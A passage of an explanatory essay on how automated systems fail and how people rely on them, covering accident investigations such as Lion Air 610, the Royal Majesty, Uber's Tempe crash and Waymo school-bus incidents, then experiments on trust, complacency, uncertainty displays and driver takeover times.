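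The investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). One of them, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, was that nobody detected the sensor's faulty calibration. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed US guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

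Before the crash, a certifier could have asked what MCAS would do if its sensor read 20 degrees too high and stayed that way. Comparing the two sensors would have made MCAS safer. A 21-degree difference between the readings doesn't show which one is right, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare the two sensors.

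A comparison is useful only if its sources are independent. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes after it left port, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The only signs were one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen.

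The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, but it never sounded. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and raised the alarm if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres away. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading, so the two positions stayed almost identical while wind and current pushed the ship west.

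The receiver also marked its data as invalid, as its maker intended. But the autopilot's maker had expected a receiver without a signal to send blanks or an unchanging position, so it hadn't programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

After about 34 hours, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automated system, their lack of training in it, its design, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

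Another receiver on the bridge, which used radio signals from land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Near Bermuda, the two receivers could normally differ by up to a mile, so an alarm that compared them might have needed a two-mile limit. The ship drifted by about half a mile an hour on average, so the alarm would have sounded after about four hours, some 30 hours before the grounding. The owner could have found the weakness by unplugging the antenna and waiting to see whether anyone on the bridge noticed.

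Medical sensors can also give readings that are wrong but plausible. In November 2025, Abbott told people to stop using certain of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they gave falsely low readings. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. The count as of 14 November, given in Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors* (2025), was 736 serious injuries and seven deaths.

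Suppose a woman's glucose is 15 mmol/L, which is much too high, but her sensor reports a normal 5. She may skip insulin that she needs, and a pump that sets its own doses may withhold it too. The reading would not set off an alarm, because 5 is a healthy level. Anyone approving such a pump should ask how the pump or its user would detect a false normal reading. The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when readings don't match their symptoms, but that works only if they notice symptoms.

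HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected and that about 60 of the injuries, and none of the deaths, were in the United States. The 860 reported injuries amount to about one for every 3,500 sensors, but this isn't a failure rate, because many false readings probably went unreported and an injury "associated with" a sensor may have had another cause. Unlike an accident report, the FDA's notice doesn't reconstruct individual cases.

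### A pedestrian the software kept relabelling

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator at the wheel. The system reported no sensor failures, and its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away. A car needs about 39 metres to stop from 72 km/h, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², so the system's inputs were good enough to prevent the crash.

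The table shows what the software did with them, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
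| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers more than 5 metres in four seconds, and that movement is obvious from a series of positions. With only one position to use after a label change, the software usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

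The software didn't need to identify her correctly to avoid her, because any object moving steadily towards the car's lane was a reason to slow down.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It wouldn't have, so the car began to slow gently and hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

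A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests the lost positions mattered more than the delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h. If it had started braking 2.7 seconds earlier, from 74 metres away, it could have stopped in time.

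An inspector could have exposed the main flaw by asking what happens to an object's recorded path when its label changes. A test with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might also have revealed it. The scenario was familiar to Uber's operators, who routinely encountered jaywalkers and practised for them with motorised dummies.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This shows the crash was preventable, but it's weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, because the engineers already knew what had happened in Tempe.

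### The wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, as its rule for side impacts required. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

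Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. It would have been a reasonable response if the software had inferred the crash correctly, but it was terrible in the crash that actually happened. The fault began in the analysis, but the rule for choosing an action was also poor, because it let the car move without first confirming that nobody was underneath it.

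If blocking the lane has an expected loss of 1 and dragging a person has a loss of 1,000, the car should move only when the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. A car that has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian can't be that confident that no one is there. The useful question for a regulator was how the car would rule out a trapped person before moving. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software's response.

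### Failures that ran through the whole chain

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. Coalition forces flew tens of thousands of sorties, so even a very rare error could cause such losses.

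Britain's Ministry of Defence held a board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's inputs were poor. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, but the battery received no valid answer, perhaps because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery also lacked a communications link that would have shown it more of the air traffic.

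The processing made matters worse. The Patriot's software used the Tornado's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

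A working transponder, narrower classification criteria, a communications link or different training might each have saved the Tornado, so picking one as the cause would be misleading. The safeguards also weren't independent, because the missing transponder reply made the wrong classification more believable, and without the link the Patriot crew had little else to check it against.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification equipment had also performed poorly in many training exercises. Commanders therefore had good reason to ask before the war what a battery would do if a friendly aircraft didn't answer.

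### Waymo cars and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 violations that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had updated the software before the recall.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in clear weather. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No",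 and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car stopped and requested help, which is usually what a designer wants from a machine that is uncertain. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the preliminary report doesn't explain why. Keeping a human involved therefore isn't a safeguard in itself. Before relying on remote assistants, a regulator should ask how often they answer correctly on test scenes with known answers, and whether a car will follow an answer that contradicts strong evidence from its own cameras.

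Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, but one bus stop can't settle it, because that would require knowing what share of stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass illegally.

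In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency is examining whether Waymo's software update was adequate. It says "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

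This shows that the update didn't solve the problem, but not that it made things worse. Waymo finished the update about three months into the school year. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before it and 30 in the six months after, 60% would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by a quarter. The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total, so outsiders can't calculate how the actual rate changed.

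The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### What investigations can't measure

Detailed records let investigators establish facts that witnesses get wrong. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that his two receivers had agreed to within about a mile on the afternoon of the grounding, when the ship must already have been more than ten miles off course. The ship's automatic log showed that the satellite receiver began repeating the same speed and two alternating courses the day before, so the NTSB could work out when the satellite data had stopped.

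Accident investigations are very good for finding how systems fail and which safeguards are missing, but poor for estimating how common those problems are. Suppose investigators find that software mislabelled an object before 8 of 10 crashes. If the software mislabels something on every trip, and almost every trip ends safely, mislabelling alone is a poor predictor of a crash. Estimating the risk requires data on uneventful trips, which investigators usually don't collect.

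Accidents that people narrowly avoid can also go unstudied. The Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash landed safely despite repeated false activations of MCAS. Someone who studied only crashes might miss that such activations weren't always fatal. The earlier flight provided much the same information about the faulty sensor as the crash did, but that information didn't reach the people who needed it because the captain's report was incomplete.

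The official "probable cause" is a poor guide to which stage needs fixing. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Software that kept a record of the woman's earlier positions could also have prevented the crash. Anyone who counted only probable causes would record a human error and miss the software flaw. The contributing factors and factual sections of an investigation report are more useful for appraising a similar machine.

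Investigators also depend on what companies give them. Uber supplied the NTSB with extensive data and a playback of the sensor readings. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

Final reports can come too late to prevent the next accident. Soon after the Lion Air crash, US regulators ordered new instructions for pilots but let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading again triggered MCAS, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash came out seven months later.

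### Judging decisions without knowing the outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people descriptions of obscure historical events and telling some of them a particular outcome. Those he told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore it. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground is likely to see every earlier clue as a clear warning.

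Good investigators reconstruct what people knew at the time. Almost two hours before the Royal Majesty ran aground, fishermen tried to radio a cruise ship in the area of its actual position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer didn't respond, because the fishermen gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was, the call didn't sound urgent, and much of the surrounding conversation was in Portuguese.

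The NTSB criticized him much more strongly for ignoring his lookouts' reports of unfamiliar red lights and of blue and white water ahead, and for telling the captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't. These criticisms don't depend on the outcome, because established seamanship already required officers to check their position by more than one method, and the captain's standing orders required him to report a missing buoy.

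Investigators can also compare a decision with what others did in similar situations. KNKT considered why the earlier Lion Air crew had continued to their destination with a constant stall warning. Boeing had records of 27 flights on which this type of warning came on during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen crews returned, three diverted and five (including the Lion Air crew) continued. The outcome of the remaining flight was unknown. The Lion Air crew's decision was therefore unusual, and KNKT could say so without relying on what happened to the next flight. It also noted that none of the three checklists the crew had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport.

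After an accident, it is easy to write the questions that would have exposed each weakness, so those questions need the same scrutiny. Some were clearly reasonable to ask beforehand. Engineers routinely ask what happens when a single sensor fails, Uber's operators knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, and the Patriot's identification problems had already appeared in exercises.

The Cruise crash is a harder case because few testers would have thought of another car throwing a pedestrian under a driverless one. But they could have asked how the car would behave after hitting something it couldn't identify, and that question would also cover a fallen cyclist or a child who had crawled under a parked car.

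## Experiments on when people rely on automation

Experimenters give two groups of people the same imperfect machine, change one thing, such as what the display shows, and compare how often each group relies on the machine and how well the group's decisions turn out. An accident investigator can't make this comparison for the Royal Majesty, because the voyage can't be rerun with a clearer warning on the bridge to see whether the officers would have checked their position.

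### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could use three automatic controllers or take over by hand. As faults appeared and disappeared, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A fault affected their trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred.

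In the second experiment, a statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. It combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automatic control. The third experiment produced similar results with different faults. In the fourth, people checked the automation more often when they didn't trust it.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, also explain the choice between manual and automatic control by trust and self-confidence. Suppose two drivers rate their car's ability in fog at 7 out of 10. One rates her own ability at 8 and takes the wheel, while the other rates his at 5 and lets the car drive. This comparison has the same form as the expected-loss criterion, but it uses the drivers' opinions instead of error rates.

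Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed a great deal with the machine's capability, while other people's hardly changed. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A general willingness to trust machines is therefore a poor sign that a user will be careless.

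The link between trust and use has held up better than Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. In a 1996 study of a similar plant, they found that operators' trust rested first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust.

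### What seeing an error does

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students at Cameron University to decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

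People can easily make the mistake of abandoning an aid that is more accurate than they are, because even a good aid will soon make an error in front of them. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten slides. Someone who is right 75% of the time and abandons the aid after its first error will then make, on average, two and a half times as many errors as the aid would have.

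Students who learned why the automated aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it wasn't reliable enough to justify this. Such an explanation can make an error seem excusable without helping anyone predict the next one. For example, a driver who learns that cameras sometimes mistake mist for a solid object may excuse needless braking, but she still doesn't know how often the car fails to detect a lorry.

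An explanation is more useful if it helps the driver recognise when the car is likely to fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, cites evidence that explanations improve reliance more when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. A driver can act on an explanation of the first kind, such as "The camera can't see beyond 50 metres now."

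People may also favour their own judgement before they have seen the automation make any errors. In three earlier experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, found that participants were biased towards relying on themselves in a visual detection task. Outside the laboratory, false alarms are a common reason people neglect automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review. They blame designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the hazard is, so that most alarms are false.

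### Complacency and automation bias

Users can also rely on a machine too much, which psychologists divide into complacency and automation bias. Complacency is not monitoring a machine closely enough when it seems to be working. Automation bias is letting a machine's advice replace a proper look at the other evidence. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency as busy people shifting their attention from the automation to other tasks, and argued that it overlaps with automation bias because both involve attention.

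Some experiments use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid gives a diagnosis, which participants can check by clicking on gauges and graphs. Each reading stays visible for only ten seconds, so the experimenters know what each person looked at. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that in two earlier studies with this system, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them hadn't checked the diagnosis properly. Few people who looked at all the necessary readings made the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it.

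Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved them. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But students with every type of aid showed complacency and automation bias, and those with the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control.

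In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a period of the aid working well. They also found that checking didn't always protect people from the aid's errors. Some people discounted readings that contradicted the aid, and others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in.

Experts make such errors too. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots with an aid that identified whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. This matters because pilots generally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by pulling back. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when its information was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Some followed wrong advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. Wrong advice did more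 harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

Checking an aid less often is reasonable if it is right 99 times in 100 and the user has other work, so missed failures are not all due to carelessness. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) cites work showing that people can miss failures even when they divide their attention optimally. For example, a person who looks at the road half the time will miss some brief events, even if that division is sensible.

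Letting trainees experience a failure seems to make them check the machine's advice more, but the camouflage experiments suggest that it may instead lead them to stop using the machine. Trainers therefore need to show the conditions in which the machine works and those in which it fails, not just that it can fail.

### The better the machine, the less prepared its supervisor

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make its human supervisor both more important and less capable. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

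Bainbridge notes from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

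Taking over from automation is difficult because manual skill fades without practice. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.

Operators get less practice as the machine improves. Suppose a driver makes 700 trips a year. If she has to take over from the car once in 100 trips, she does so seven times a year. If the car improves and she has to take over only once in 10,000 trips, she does so about once every 14 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

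Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise in a simulator. Airlines can organise this for pilots, but nobody does so for car owners. Simulators can't reproduce faults no one has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She advised against artificially increasing the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine.

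Bainbridge also wanted machines to fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot did before the ATR-72 crash. She thought failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Bainbridge's argument shows that a regulator shouldn't assume the human backup stays equally reliable as automation improves. It doesn't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall, because a better machine also needs human help less often. If a car becomes 100 times less likely to need help and its driver becomes three times more likely to fail when taking over, failed takeovers still become about 33 times rarer.

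### Showing pilots and drivers how certain the machine is

If people can't watch a machine continuously, it may help to tell them when to watch. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

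Pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

In a 2013 simulator experiment described by Kunze and colleagues, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues showed drivers a similar display, with seven bars representing the car's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than a control group did, but took over faster when they had to. Such a display can let people look away safely if it is accurate, but if the car is wrongly certain, they may be looking away when they need to take over.

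Kunze and colleagues tested 34 drivers in simulated fog. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. Visibility ranged from 91 to about 1,000 metres. Everyone experienced the same scenario, but only one group had a display showing the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, with visibility at its lowest, the car prompted the driver to take over because a vehicle had stopped ahead.

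| Measure | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | Fell as fog thickened | Did not vary with the fog |
| Attention to driving | Rose in thick fog | No significant change |
| First steering or pedal input after the request | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference could be chance) |
| Closest approach, as time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

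Drivers without the display could have seen the fog by looking up, but the fog made no difference to their stated trust. Drivers with the display didn't start to respond significantly sooner, but they kept further from danger and swerved less sharply. They had probably already understood more of the traffic around them, since they answered more questions about it correctly when the experimenters paused the simulation.

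The display had drawbacks. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they reported more effort. They also completed fewer search tasks even in clear air. Drivers might not keep up that effort for months with a car that rarely fails. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice without looking straight at them.

The heartbeat also tracked the simulated fog perfectly, whereas a real car has to estimate how much its sensors have deteriorated and may get it wrong. The experiment shows what drivers can do with accurate information about the inputs, but not whether a car can supply it.

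### Better trust without better decisions

Accurate trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI model also made this prediction. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

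Zhang and colleagues gave participants training and some helpful statistics so that they could perform about as well as the model. Some participants saw the model's prediction before deciding, while others had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it. Some also saw the model's confidence in each case, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". These confidence scores were well calibrated.

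The scores helped people trust the model more when more trust was warranted, even when they had to delegate blindly. But joint accuracy didn't improve. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason may be that the people and the model found the same cases difficult. Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions. It has high confidence in 80 of them and gets 72 right. It has low confidence in the other 20 and gets 12 right, so 84 are correct in total. The table shows the results if a person takes over the 20 low-confidence cases.

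| Person's accuracy on the unsure cases | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82 |
| 60% | 84 |
| 80% | 88 |

Knowing when the machine is unsure helps only if the person does better than the machine in those cases. This may explain why the pilots benefited and the people predicting incomes didn't. A pilot can feel how the aircraft responds, information the icing aid may lack. The people predicting incomes mostly had the same facts as the model. A driver in fog is somewhere in between, because fog impairs her eyes as well as the cameras, but she may understand the traffic better than the software does.

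Experiments in which the machine is far better than the person can be misleading, because anything that increases reliance on the machine will look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study of detecting deception in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Confidence-building features such as a stated accuracy raised people's scores, but they made people accept the AI's answers more often whether those answers were right or wrong.

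Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made it less clear whether showing people a system's confidence and explanations helps. Participants in these studies usually answer questions or classify data rather than control vehicles.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their own accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. When explanations were added, accuracy was 48.8% and confidence rose. The test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. Still, the results suggest that people can feel better informed without making better decisions. Participants were also less likely to accept a conflicting answer from the AI if they had been confident beforehand, with the odds falling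 by about 42% for each extra point of confidence.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict people's decisions to switch, although its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but the AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. A driver may likewise give months of uneventful trips more weight than a warning on the dashboard.

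The wording of a warning also matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* also cites evidence that hedged answers made people less willing to accept an AI's advice without making their decisions more accurate. A permanent notice that "the system may make mistakes" probably has the same effect, since it is the same in fog and sunshine. Ordered levels of uncertainty, such as Helldin's bars, may do better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which such levels helped people adjust their use of a model, but warns that attempts to calibrate trust don't always succeed.

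*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes experiments in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. That makes sense if people otherwise ignore good advice, as they seem to have done in the experiment with the 76% accurate AI. Exaggerating confidence would be dangerous in a car, because the car would also do it in fog, and drivers who found out might later ignore accurate warnings.

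The broadest evidence on joint decisions is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a human supervisor therefore doesn't automatically improve decisions, and a maker who claims that it does should have tested the person and the system together.

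### How long drivers need to take over

The times of 2.09 and 2.36 seconds in the fog experiment measure how long drivers took to first touch a control, not how long they took to be driving safely. Both groups had 7 seconds before they would have hit the stopped vehicle. In an earlier simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but generally took over less well.

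Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found a similar pattern in reaction times when they combined 129 studies in 2019. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. A short takeover time can therefore reflect an emergency rather than a well-prepared driver, so regulators should also look at what drivers did next.

A car can warn its driver only after it detects a problem, which limits how long a warning its maker can provide. At 70 mph, a 7-second warning about a stationary vehicle means detecting it 219 metres away. Visibility in the fog experiment had fallen to 91 metres, so a camera could not have given that warning. If a car detected the vehicle at 91 metres, the driver would have 2.9 seconds before reaching it. If she took 2.36 seconds to touch a control, she would by then be about 17 metres from the vehicle.

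It would be better for the car to brake. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it would need about 86 metres to stop, so it could just avoid the collision. In fog, the car can reasonably ask the driver to take over as visibility begins to fall, but once an obstacle has appeared at the edge of what the sensors can detect, it is too late to involve a distracted driver.

### What users can judge for themselves

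Many drivers start with mistaken beliefs about what their cars can do. In 2019, the IIHS published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any other name, including "Super Cruise", which General Motors designed for hands-free driving. The names led some drivers to overestimate a system and others to underestimate one.

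Owning such a car doesn't reliably correct these beliefs. In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems that require the driver to pay attention. 53% of those with Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPilot Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

Users can only partly judge whether a system's inputs are adequate. A driver can see fog, but in the fog experiment, drivers without a display didn't reduce their trust because of it. A driver also can't tell whether water has settled on the camera's window or whether the car has a working radar. A user of satellite navigation or a glucose sensor may be unable to check the reading with her own senses, and then she needs a message from the machine or a second instrument.

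Users can't tell whether a system's processing is sound by watching what it does, because faulty reasoning can still produce a correct action. The experiments give little reason to expect explanations to solve this problem, because people who hear an explanation tend to become more confident in the system whether or not that confidence is warranted. Users therefore have to rely on someone else's inspection of the processing.

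People are best at judging output accuracy, as long as errors are frequent and visible. A driver soon learns whether her car brakes for shadows on her usual road, but she learns much less about dangerous failures to brake, partly because they are rare and partly because careful driving prevents them. If she brakes every time a lorry appears in mist, she will never find out whether the car would have braked. Her experience also comes from particular conditions, so a maker can help her most by telling her when those conditions no longer apply.

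### From the laboratory to the road

People might check a machine more carefully when they could die by hitting a lorry than when they could lose 2 cents for a wrong prediction, so experiments with small stakes could exaggerate complacency. The life-support studies show that many people will accept a wrong diagnosis, but we shouldn't expect the same 21% or 75% in a hospital.

Other features of experiments probably make people look more vigilant than they are. Participants know someone is observing them, and failures come much more often than in real use. Kunze and colleagues included only one takeover request to make failures less frequent, but one in 20 minutes is still unrealistically frequent. They cite research suggesting that people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer, so drivers may do worse in real use.

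Experience with automation can matter too. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, so results from students may not apply to professionals. The icing experiments used pilots and a realistic task, so they are better evidence about cockpits than the camouflage slides are. They may not apply to car owners, most of whom don't receive the regular training that pilots do.

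The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to other settings than its size. Errors reduced trust both with camouflage slides and in a simulated plant, and displays of uncertainty improved trust among both pilots and drivers. The takeover times need more caution because the drivers in the fog experiment had just spent 30 to 40 minutes practising in the simulator, including several emergency manoeuvres, and the experimenters had told them that the car might ask them to take over. A regulator who used their 2-second average as a safety margin would be assuming that every driver on the motorway had the same recent practice and warning.

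## How regulators question makers and grant approval

A carmaker has records from millions of real trips, including what the cameras captured before each crash and how drivers responded to warnings. Experimenters rarely see these records, but a regulator can demand them. U.S. regulators usually do so after the cars are on the road. In Europe and in aviation, makers must satisfy an authority before their products enter service.

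### Nine crashes in poor visibility

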